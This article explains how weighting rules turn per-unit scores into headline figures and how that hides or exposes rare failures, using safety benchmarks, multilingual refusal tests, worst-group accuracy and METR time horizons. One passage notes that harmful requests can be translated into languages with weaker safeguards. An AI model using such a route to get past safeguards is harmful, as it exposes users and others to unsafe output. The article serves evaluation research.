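# How the weighting of scores hides or exposes rare failures in AI evaluation

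## How per-unit scores become one headline number

AI evaluation is the practice of giving an AI system a set of inputs and scoring what it does with them. Testing a chatbot or a coding agent can take thousands of inputs, but developers and outside testers mostly publish a single figure, such as a 94% pass rate, and people choosing between systems compare those figures. To produce the figure, a person or a script merges many scores into one. The merging rule makes little difference when a system does about equally well on everything, but it matters a great deal when the system behaves well nearly all the time and badly in a few unusual situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

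A *unit* is any one of the things that evaluators score separately before merging: a prompt, a task, a language, a category of harm. Write $s_i$ for the score of unit $i$. In the examples below it is usually a failure rate, so lower is better. The merged figure is the *headline score*, and in most evaluations it is a weighted mean:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The weight $w_i$ limits how much unit $i$ can change the headline number. If a unit with weight 0.05 goes from never failing to always failing, the headline failure rate rises by five percentage points.

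Weights also determine a score's *estimand*, the quantity in the world that the score is meant to estimate. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) applies this idea to public rankings of AI agents. The same test runs can yield one score for the benchmark's own mix of tasks and another for any other mix a reader cares about. The second score is the average of the success rates within each group of tasks, weighted by that group's share of the new mix. Both scores are valid, but it is a mistake to read one as the other. Every unit with a positive weight also needs data. In one collection of web-agent runs that Huang analyses, the model Llama 3.3 has no runs on the visual tasks, so ranking it under any weighting that includes those tasks requires guessing.

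### The main rules for merging

*Frequency weighting* sets each unit's weight to $f_i$, its share of the data or of the deployment distribution (the mix of inputs the system receives in real use). With deployment shares, the headline number estimates the chance that a random request from real use fails.

*Uniform weighting* gives each of $n$ units the weight $1/n$, however rare it is. The headline number then estimates the average score on requests drawn by picking a kind of request at random, then picking a request of that kind. This mix of requests may not match that of any real population of users.

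*Worst-case aggregation* reports only the worst unit's score. A weighted mean cannot exceed the largest value it averages, so the worst unit's failure rate is also an upper bound on the headline failure rate for any mix of the same units. This bound is useful when nobody knows what the traffic will be.

A *tail average* is the mean over only the worst units. Risk managers in finance call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in language models, gives each prompt a graded risk value $L$ and finds the threshold $v$ that 95% of prompts stay at or below. Its main measure for comparing models on safety is $E[L \mid L \ge v]$, roughly the mean over the worst 5% of prompts. A tail average is the same as worst-case aggregation when the tail is a single unit, and the same as the ordinary mean when the tail includes every unit.

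A tail average, the mean over the worst-scoring prompts, is more informative when scores are graded than when they are pass/fail. Suppose each prompt either passes or fails, and 2% fail. The worst 5% then contains all the failures plus some passes, so its failure rate is 40%, which is the overall rate times twenty. The tail average adds no new information until failures fill the tail. It also takes a lot of testing to estimate. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that runs of a language-model agent seldom reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes, such as a step where a tool returned a wrong value, so complete runs use nearly all of the testing budget on other states.

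None of these rules takes account of how much harm a failure does, which is the job of severity weighting.

Frequency and uniform weighting turn out to be two settings of one formula. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, weight each language by its number of speakers raised to a power. In general terms, with $t$ for the exponent:

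$$w_i = \frac{f_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j f_j^{\,t}}$$

At $t=1$ this is frequency weighting. At $t=0$ all units count the same, because every $f_i^0$ equals 1. Values in between shrink the differences in weight. At $t=\tfrac12$, for example, a unit 10,000 times rarer than another gets 1/100 of its weight.

### An assistant with one rare weakness

Suppose 90% of an assistant's requests are everyday ones, 9.99% are specialist and 0.01% are of one rare kind. It fails on 0.1% of the everyday requests, 1% of the specialist ones and 60% of the rare ones. Its headline failure rate is about 0.2% if each kind is weighted by its share of traffic, and about 20% if all three kinds are weighted equally.

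| Rule | Weight on the rare kind | Headline failure rate | Headline once the rare kind never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency weighting ($t=1$) | 0.01% | 0.196% | 0.190% |
| In between ($t=\tfrac12$) | 0.78% | 0.79% | 0.32% |
| Uniform weighting ($t=0$) | 33.3% | 20.4% | 0.37% |
| Worst-case aggregation | 100% | 60% | 1% |

In ten million requests, the assistant fails 9,000 times on everyday requests, 9,990 times on specialist ones and 600 times on the rare kind. If its developer fixed all 600 rare failures, the frequency-weighted failure rate would fall from 0.196% to 0.190%. Cutting everyday failures from 9,000 to 8,400 would lower it by the same amount, so someone watching only this number could not tell which repair had been made. They might not notice either repair, because a tester would need about four million randomly drawn requests before the fix and another four million after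 it to separate the two rates by two standard errors.

The other rules have the opposite weakness, because they obscure how often users meet failures. A user of this assistant meets a failure about once in 510 requests, which a reader couldn't infer from the uniform figure of 20.4%. If the developer removed all 9,000 everyday failures, the uniform figure would fall by 0.03 points. If the developer removed all 18,990 failures outside the rare kind, the worst-case figure would still be 60%.

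A tail average depends on whether "the worst part" means the worst kinds of request or the worst slice of traffic. The mean over the worst two of the three kinds, counted equally, is 30.5%. The mean over the worst 1% of traffic is 1.6%, because that slice contains the rare requests and about a hundred times as many specialist ones.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or only on the proportion of passes and fails. As an illustration, they took the rates at which models failed to refuse harmful requests in the AIR 2024 benchmark and multiplied each category's rate by how often that category appears in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet failed to refuse at similar rates on sexual content (17.4%) and on violence and extremism (15.3%).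 After weighting, failures on sexual content were more than eight times as frequent as failures on violence and extremism, because users ask for sexual content far more often.

This recalculation can change the ranking of models when categories are combined, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. It does preserve it within one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. In their own figures, with the four categories they list weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus fails to refuse 14.9% of the time and the small Llama 3 8B model 17.1%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, sexual content gets 86% of the weight. Llama refuses more of that content than Opus does, so the failure rates become 28.9% for Opus and 19.8% for Llama.

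There are two reasons to be cautious about those last two figures. WildChat is not a representative sample of all chatbot use, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts in a benchmark category also differ from those users send in that category, and may be much harder or blunter. Reweighting the categories can't correct this because it leaves the mix of prompts within each category unchanged.

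### Weights that nobody chose

Many evaluations report a plain average over all test items, which implicitly weights each unit by its number of items. If unit $i$ supplies $n_i$ of the $N$ items, the plain average equals $\sum_i (n_i/N)\,s_i$. A test set drawn at random from traffic therefore weights units by frequency, but only roughly. For the assistant above, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have about a 90% chance of containing no rare requests, in which case the rare kind would get zero weight.

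Most test sets contain what their makers could find, not a random sample. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, has 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source repositories. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), 231 come from the web framework Django, two from the plotting library seaborn and one from the web framework Flask. Django therefore has 46% of the weight in the headline score and Flask 0.2%. When Huang rescored 134 submissions with each repository counting equally, scores moved by up to 12.0 points. One submission that had tied for the best raw score fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, below another that fell only from 78.8% to 78.0%.

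But under equal repository weights, the only Flask task controls a twelfth of the score, so solving or missing it moves the headline by 8.3 points, compared with 0.04 for a Django bug. Huang's uncertainty intervals for the two submissions overlap almost entirely. Of the 45 pairings among the ten best raw scores, 39 were too close or too noisy to call under equal repository weights, and only one changed in a way that Huang could attribute to the choice of weights. Rankings can also change when scores hardly move. In *SWE-Time* (2026), a test of how well models understand code repositories over time, case weighting and equal repository weighting gave similar scores, but a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model swapped places.

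Safety scores also hide unequal weights, sometimes through two levels of averaging. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) computes a model's headline score as the mean of its scores on five benchmarks, whose published sizes range from 100 prompts to 58,492 questions. Because the benchmarks count equally, an item in a small benchmark counts far more than one in a large benchmark. For a 2026 release of the leaderboard, AIMS, a Stanford laboratory that publishes item-level results, lists 100 items in *SimpleSafetyTests* and 995 in *Anthropic Red Team*, so each *SimpleSafetyTests* item counts about ten times as much.

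Within a single benchmark, the weights again depend on item counts. HarmBench, another of the five, contains harmful requests that a model should refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 of its items, of which 100 concern copyright, 56 chemical or biological harm and 25 harassment. Copyright therefore has nearly twice the weight of chemical and biological harm. A model that complied with all 56 chemical and biological requests and behaved perfectly everywhere else would lose 14 points on HarmBench and under 3 on the HELM Safety headline score.

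Stewart and colleagues also found that models that do well on direct harmful requests tend to do well on requests with a longer context (the two underlying abilities have a correlation of 0.785), but that both abilities are less strongly correlated with the one underlying the copyright items (0.451 and 0.603). They suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. Copyright, the largest single category in the average, may therefore measure something other than willingness to refuse.

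A benchmark's formal weight can also differ from its actual influence on a ranking. SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team together make up two fifths of the headline score, but they do little to separate the models because nearly every model passes nearly every item. The ranking therefore depends more on HarmBench.

Some designers choose their weights deliberately. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories and found fraud and system intrusion heavily over-represented, while self-harm and violations of personal privacy were scarce. It added newly written prompts until every category had ten, so a plain average over the 440 items weights every category equally. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of agents on workplace tasks, kept its uneven counts (11 tasks in human resources, 23 in procurement and operations) but weighted the six domain scores equally,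 arguing that an agent ready for production has to be competent in all of them. That gives readers a reason they can argue with, which the django count of 231 does not.

Researchers in text classification faced these issues long before chatbots. A program that sorts newswire stories into more than a hundred topics has a score for each topic, and some topics have very few stories. *Micro-averaging* pools all the individual decisions before scoring them, so big classes dominate. *Macro-averaging* scores each class first and then takes the unweighted mean of the class scores, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) formally defines it. At least for simple measures, such as the share of each class that the program gets right, these are the same as frequency and uniform weighting. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in three classes.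 The program classifies 80 correctly, for a micro-average of 80.0%, but it finds only half of one small class, and the macro-average of the three class rates is 74.4%. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) lists a compromise that weights a class by $-f_i \log_2 f_i$ (up to a constant), which reduces the dominance of large classes but would do little for a very rare one. In the example of the assistant, it gives the rare kind a weight of 0.28%.

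### Where one unit stops and the next begins

Uniform weighting is less neutral than it looks because it depends on what evaluators count as one unit, which they often decide without much thought. The examples below divide the same assistant's traffic into units in different ways, with the same failures on the same requests.

| Units | Frequency | Uniform | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three kinds | 0.196% | 20.4% | 60% |
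| Specialist and rare merged into one kind | 0.196% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
| Everyday requests split into ten equal kinds | 0.196% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Rare kind split into halves failing at 100% and 20% | 0.196% | 30.3% | 100% |

The first column stays put for a simple reason. If a unit with share $f$ splits into parts with shares $f_a$ and $f_b$, its failure rate is the average of theirs, $s = (f_a s_a + f_b s_b)/f$, and so $f s = f_a s_a + f_b s_b$. The contribution to the headline is the same before and after. For the general formula with exponent $t$, splitting a unit into $k$ equal parts multiplies its weight, before rescaling, by

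$$\frac{k\,(f/k)^t}{f^t} = k^{1-t},$$

which equals 1 only at $t=1$. Every rule in the family that gives rare units extra weight therefore also gives extra weight to whatever the evaluators happened to divide finely.

Splitting a unit into smaller ones can raise the worst-case failure rate but never lower it, because the worst part of a unit is at least as bad as the whole. If every request is its own unit, the worst case is 100% as soon as the assistant fails once. Evaluators can make the worst case look better by merging categories, or make the uniform average look better by adding a few more varieties of easy question.

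Scores can become unevenly weighted unintentionally as benchmarks accumulate, because new ones often resemble old ones. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which looks at tests for AI that acts in the physical world, found that model rankings were positively correlated between every pair of benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.487. It warns that averaging over such a collection gives disproportionate weight to abilities that several benchmarks measure.

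Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, try to solve this problem by calculating weights from how similar the tasks are. An evaluator first sets a distance between every two tasks. A weighting function then makes close neighbours share weight, so adding a near-copy of a task takes weight from that task and its neighbours and leaves distant tasks almost untouched. Every task keeps some weight, and a small change in a task changes its weight only slightly. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that such functions exist when the tasks are points in Euclidean space. But the evaluator has to choose the distances, and two evaluators who disagree about whether phishing and romance scams are nearly the same will still get different headline numbers.

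Attempts to weight easy and hard items neutrally face a similar problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a set of weights along a scale from easy to hard. It shows that the further those weights are from the ones an evaluator wants, the more the measured gap between two models can differ from the true one, and that this can even reverse their order. For evaluators with no preference, it recommends equal weight along the whole scale. But the effect of equal weighting depends on how the scale is drawn, because stretching the hard end makes the hard items count for more.

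## Groups of users: weighting by population, by language or by the worst group

When the units are groups of people, such as the speakers of different languages, the weights determine how much each group's experience counts. Blasi and colleagues set out the options for language technology across the world's roughly 6,500 languages. They collected published results on tasks including translation, question answering and speech synthesis, and gave each language $l$ a *utility*, which is its performance as a share of the best possible performance:

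$$u_l = \frac{\text{performance}_l}{\text{theoretical maximum performance}}$$

If the theoretical maximum is undefined or out of reach, they divide by the best result for any language instead. They then average the utilities, weighting each language by its *demand* $d_l$, which is proportional to $n_l^{\tau}$, where $n_l$ is the number of speakers and $\tau$ is the exponent called $t$ above:

$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)}\, u_l$$

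The global metric $M_\tau$ is 0 if nobody benefits from the technology and 1 if it works perfectly in every language. Each speaker counts equally at $\tau=1$, and each language counts equally at $\tau=0$.

*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance* (2021) reports that translation from English scores 0.25 when languages are weighted by number of speakers and about 0.005 when all languages are weighted equally. Translation into English falls from 0.27 to about the same level, although a figure in the paper puts its speaker-weighted score at 0.49. Question answering scores 0.36 when weighted by speakers. Its tests cover only 17 languages, so even perfect answers in all 17 would score no more than 17/6,500, or about 0.003, with equal weighting.

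These drops come mostly from untested languages, which count as zero, rather than from poor performance in small languages that have been tested. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) turned the metric into a running leaderboard for 6,671 languages, and its figures allow a rough check. For named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), the best systems score 0.449 when languages are weighted by number of speakers and 0.0067 when they are weighted equally. The languages covered have 59% of the world's population, so the average utility per covered speaker is 0.449/0.593, or 0.76. If the systems cover all 60 languages that have data for the task, the average utility per covered language is 0.0067 × 6,671/60, or about 0.74. These averages are nearly the same, so almost the whole drop comes from coverage.

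Song and colleagues show both scores, but they needed a single exponent to decide which languages are the most under-served and how much credit a new submission gets. They chose $\tau=0.4$ to balance serving all speakers against serving all languages. That aim justifies a value between 0 and 1, but it would support 0.3 or 0.5 just as well. At 0.4, a language with a thousand times as many speakers as another gets about 16 times the weight, so large languages still rank high among the under-served. The three most under-served languages for named entity recognition were Mandarin, Western Punjabi and Wu Chinese.

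### Three languages under each rule

Suppose three languages have 900 million, 90 million and 10 million speakers, and a technology's utility in them is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The last column of the table gives the language in which perfect technology would raise the headline score the most.

| Rule | Weights (large, middle, small) | Headline score | Best language to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
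| By speakers ($\tau=1$) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.87 | Large (+0.09) |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 70%, 22%, 7% | 0.78 | Middle (+0.09) |
| $\tau=0.4$ | 64%, 25%, 11% | 0.75 | Middle (+0.10) |
| By language ($\tau=0$) | 33% each | 0.57 | Small (+0.27) |
| Worst language | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.2 | Small (+0.40) |

If scores are weighted by number of speakers, the overall score would still round to 0.87 even if somebody built perfect technology for the smallest language. The choice of exponent also changes which language a developer should improve next. Blasi and colleagues found this pattern in real data on grammatical parsing, where the most valuable language to improve is Mandarin at $\tau=1$ and Amharic at $\tau=0.4$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, Warlpiri, an Aboriginal Australian language with a few thousand speakers, enters the top three.

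Weighting by speakers gives every person the same weight. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, chose $\tau=1$ for this reason in a study of Indian languages, describing their aim as "people-centric". Weighting by language gives each speaker of the smallest language in the example 90 times as much weight as a speaker of the largest. Someone who defends this has to value languages for more than the benefit to their present speakers, perhaps because a community is more likely to abandon a language that its phones and computers can't handle. That seems a reasonable concern, but it's a different aim from helping as many people as possible.

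Splitting a language into several adds weight here too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between languages are unclear. If ten Arabic dialects were reclassified as ten languages, Arabic speakers would get ten times the weight at $\tau=0$.

But GlobalBench counts only first-language speakers, so it leaves out everyone who uses English or Swahili as a second language. An average can also rise while the gap between groups widens, which Khanuja and colleagues describe as making the "rich richer". They therefore also report a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when performance is equal across languages and approaches 1 when a single language out of many gets all the benefit.

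In the three-language example, the Gini coefficient is 0.27. Raising the largest language's score to a perfect 1 increases the speaker-weighted headline score from 0.87 to 0.96 and the Gini coefficient to 0.30, so the two numbers together show who gained. The Gini coefficient is uninformative on its own, because halving all three utilities would leave it at 0.27.

Worst-case aggregation across all 6,500 languages would be uninformative, because the headline score for each task would be zero until someone had tested it in every language. The rule only works with a shorter list of groups, and the score then depends on which groups whoever writes the list chooses to include.

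### Worst-group accuracy

Research on image classification shows how much a good list of groups can reveal. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied models that learn shortcuts, meaning cues that usually go with the right answer but don't determine it, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. To build the Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photos of birds onto pictures of land or water, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background gets most images right but fails on the exceptions.

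Worst-group evaluation splits a dataset into groups by combining the correct answer with a misleading cue, then reports the accuracy of the worst group beside the average. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task is to identify hair colour and the misleading cue is gender. In MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the cue is a negation such as "never".

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
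|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training images. If the test images have the same mix and blond men are the worst group, the model's errors on them lower its average accuracy by only half a percentage point. A developer who looked only at the average would have little reason to investigate.

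Sagawa and colleagues then trained models to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error. At first this made little or no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, because the models were large enough to memorise the training examples and had almost no training error in any group. The method worked once they also stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 41.1% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Someone choosing between the two models by average accuracy would pick the first, which misclassifies most blond men.

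This method requires a group label for every training example. The researchers knew which shortcuts to look for, and in Waterbirds they had built the shortcut into the data themselves.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when nobody has labelled the important group. One of its cases is a model that detects collapsed lungs, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87.

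About 80% of the cases of collapsed lung in the test set had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal, than on patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

The collection has labels for 14 chest conditions but none for drains. A worst-group score over the 14 conditions would not have shown the failure, because all the collapsed lungs would have been in one group. A radiologist found it by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain.

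Experts can also list subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The subtle fractures made up 6% of all fractures but about a third of the misses (about four of roughly twelve). With only 38 cases, one more or one fewer miss would change the subgroup's detection rate by 2.6 percentage points.

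Both approaches depend on people. An expert can't list a subgroup that nobody has thought of, and someone reading through errors may overlook a pattern that appears in only a few cases. The researchers therefore tried an automatic method that sorts images into clusters by the model's internal features and compares the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so a person looking at the clusters would probably have noticed the difference. The method barely worked on a set of limb X-rays, where images showing metal hardware, one of the known subgroups, made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

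The labels hospitals already have may also be the wrong ones for finding a model's failures. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found no significant association between missed abnormalities and either race or breast density. Misses were more likely when the abnormality was an architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. A worst-group score by race could have looked reassuring even though the model missed one type of abnormality more often.

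### Model safety in different languages

Languages are easier to label than chest drains, so testers can report safety for each language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found chatbots protect users less well in languages with little training data, even when those users aren't trying to get around the safeguards. Several tests from 2026 measure the size of these differences.

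*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful evaluation, a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes and related offices. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Human annotators made the final decision on whether each response was acceptable. The report labels the models A and B but doesn't identify which is which.

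The other tests used an AI model to judge the responses. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 75 prompts in each of six languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scores each response from 0 (full compliance with a harmful request) to 1 (refusal).

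| Test | Average over languages | Spread between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues, model A | 85.1% acceptable | Every language above 80% |
| Vij and colleagues, model B | 73.7% acceptable | Every language above 60% |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, ten models | 50.5% safe, 18.7% unsafe | Safe share varies by over 17% |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | 7.8% unsafe | 0% in English, 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali |
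| *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.65 in English, 0.49 in the other three |

The weighting matters very little in some of these results. Model A scores no more than about five points below its average in any language, so any mix of the ten languages would give a similar headline score. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00 under every weighting because filters on their APIs blocked every prompt before the models could answer. Three of the other twelve models score slightly higher across all four languages than in English alone.

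Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception and has the largest change. It ranks fourth of those twelve models on English prompts but joint eighth when all four languages count equally. Its score drops from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across the four languages. This comparison understates the gap because the four-language average includes English, and the implied average for the other three languages is about 0.49. All four languages are widely used and have plenty of training data, so the test doesn't measure performance in less common ones.

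An average over languages can also hide differences between kinds of harm. On jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models that Vij and colleagues tested gave acceptable responses only about half the time. English did better overall, but on privacy it trailed the best other language by about 8 points for model A and 14 for model B. A developer who looked only for the worst language would have missed this weakness in English.

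Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages, but this figure doesn't by itself show that safety hardly transfers between languages. They used four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous), so a harmless answer in Hindi and a refusal in Tamil count as a disagreement. Requiring all 12 labels to match is also a strict test. If each language version independently got a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match for only about one prompt in eight, roughly the rate they found.

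Their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human annotators only moderately well (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the inconsistency may come from the judge. Vij and colleagues' AI judge also disagreed with their human annotators, on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. These disagreement rates are as large as many of the gaps between languages.

### Whose safety the headline describes

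Suppose 90% of requests to Llama are in English and the rest are spread evenly over the other five languages. Based on the test results, its failure rate would then be 0.9% weighted by traffic, 7.8% with languages weighted equally, and 10.7% in the worst languages. The 0.9% figure is the right one for estimating the total number of harmful responses, but it doesn't describe any group of users. Llama gave no unsafe responses to the 75 English prompts, but it gave them to about 9% of the prompts in the other languages.

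The argument for weighting each language equally is weaker for safety than for translation. Someone might want good translation in a small language to help keep that language alive, but an unsafe answer harms the person who gets it or acts on it, and each person harmed counts equally, whatever language they speak. The equal-language average is still useful as a stopgap when a developer doesn't know who the users will be.

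The worst-language figure is the most relevant when the aim is to protect people. It measures how often the model fails speakers of that language, which neither average does. It also matters to everyone else, because anyone who wants help with something harmful can translate the request into the language with the weakest safeguards, a kind of switching that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri warn about. But the figure is also the easiest to get wrong. The five non-English languages in the Llama test had between five and eight unsafe responses each, so which one came last could easily be due to chance. English had no unsafe responses, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

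None of these figures covers untested languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a persistent gap between the languages that safety researchers study and those that deployed models serve. Blasi and colleagues count an untested language as a complete failure, but safety testers usually leave it out of the average, which gives its speakers a weight of zero.

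## Benchmark tasks: family weights, harmonic means and minimum scores

When the units are tasks in a benchmark, their weights often depend on how easy each task was to copy. A team that has built one task can usually make variants of it cheaply, and in a plain average every variant counts as much as an entirely new task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with between 1 and 20 similar tasks in each. To limit the influence of the large families, it gives each task the weight

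$$w = n^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family. The family's total weight is then $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. In a family of 16, each task counts a quarter as much as a task with no relatives, so the whole family counts four times as much as a family of one. Without the weights it would count 16 times as much, and if every family counted equally it would count the same. METR's rule is the $t=\tfrac12$ setting of the formula that connects frequency and uniform weighting, with the number of tasks in a family in place of its share of traffic.

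### From task scores to a time horizon

METR's headline score is a *time horizon*, not an average. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to attempt it. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the task's length $T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fitted value of $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The fitted slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026, at about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

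A 50% horizon can hide tasks on which a model always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In its March 2026 note, METR tried other reasonable ways to do the analysis and found that the family weights were one of the least important choices.

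| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the family weights | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Fit a different curve (Opus 4.6) | Estimates differ by up to 1.5 times | Estimates differ by up to 2 times |
| Leave out tasks that are public (Opus 4.6) | Down 40% | Down about 25% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours (recent models) | Down 10–15% | Little change |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths (Opus 4.6) | Down about 25–40% | Up about 10–20% |

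Most of these changes fall within METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The 40% drop when public tasks are excluded comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. These five tasks affect the result more than the family weights do.

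The curve also brings in a second kind of weighting, which METR didn't choose deliberately. The fitting procedure looks for the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl[S_i \log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr],$$

where $S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeeded. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% costs $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% costs 6.9, ten times as much. Models do occasionally fail very short tasks, so the procedure settles on a shallower curve that makes those failures less surprising, and this pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down.

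METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The curve that predicted best used the same slope for every model.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

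METR pointed out in January 2026 that some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. But METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because doing so would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A standard calculation gives a similar number. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so a claim of 99% reliability at the usual 95% confidence requires a perfect record on at least about 300 tasks. METR's current suite has fewer than 300 tasks in total, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

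Labelling errors would also have to be far rarer than 1%. If 2% of the tasks were mislabelled, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks also need to be diverse, because 300 variants of a few ideas could all miss the kind of task on which the model would fail in real use.

The curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR suggests on its results page that horizons at higher reliability probably follow a similar trend over time, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This is weak evidence because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, and METR warns that they aren't fully independent estimates.

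### Means that give bad scores more influence

METR's family weights take no account of how well a model did on a task. Some other rules give a unit more influence when its score is bad. (Higher scores are better in the rest of these examples.)

Search engines provided an early case. The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, compares search systems on a shared list of requests, which it calls topics. In a plain average over topics, a system that does well on most requests can return almost nothing useful for a few and still look good. The conference's Robust track set out to expose such failures. Voorhees (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, describes a new measure that averages the topic scores with a geometric mean:

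$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

Doubling any one of the $n$ scores multiplies $G$ by $2^{1/n}$. The 2004 track had 250 topics, so raising one topic's score from 0.01 to 0.02 would increase the geometric mean by 0.28%, and so would raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. The second improvement raises an ordinary mean 40 times as much as the first.

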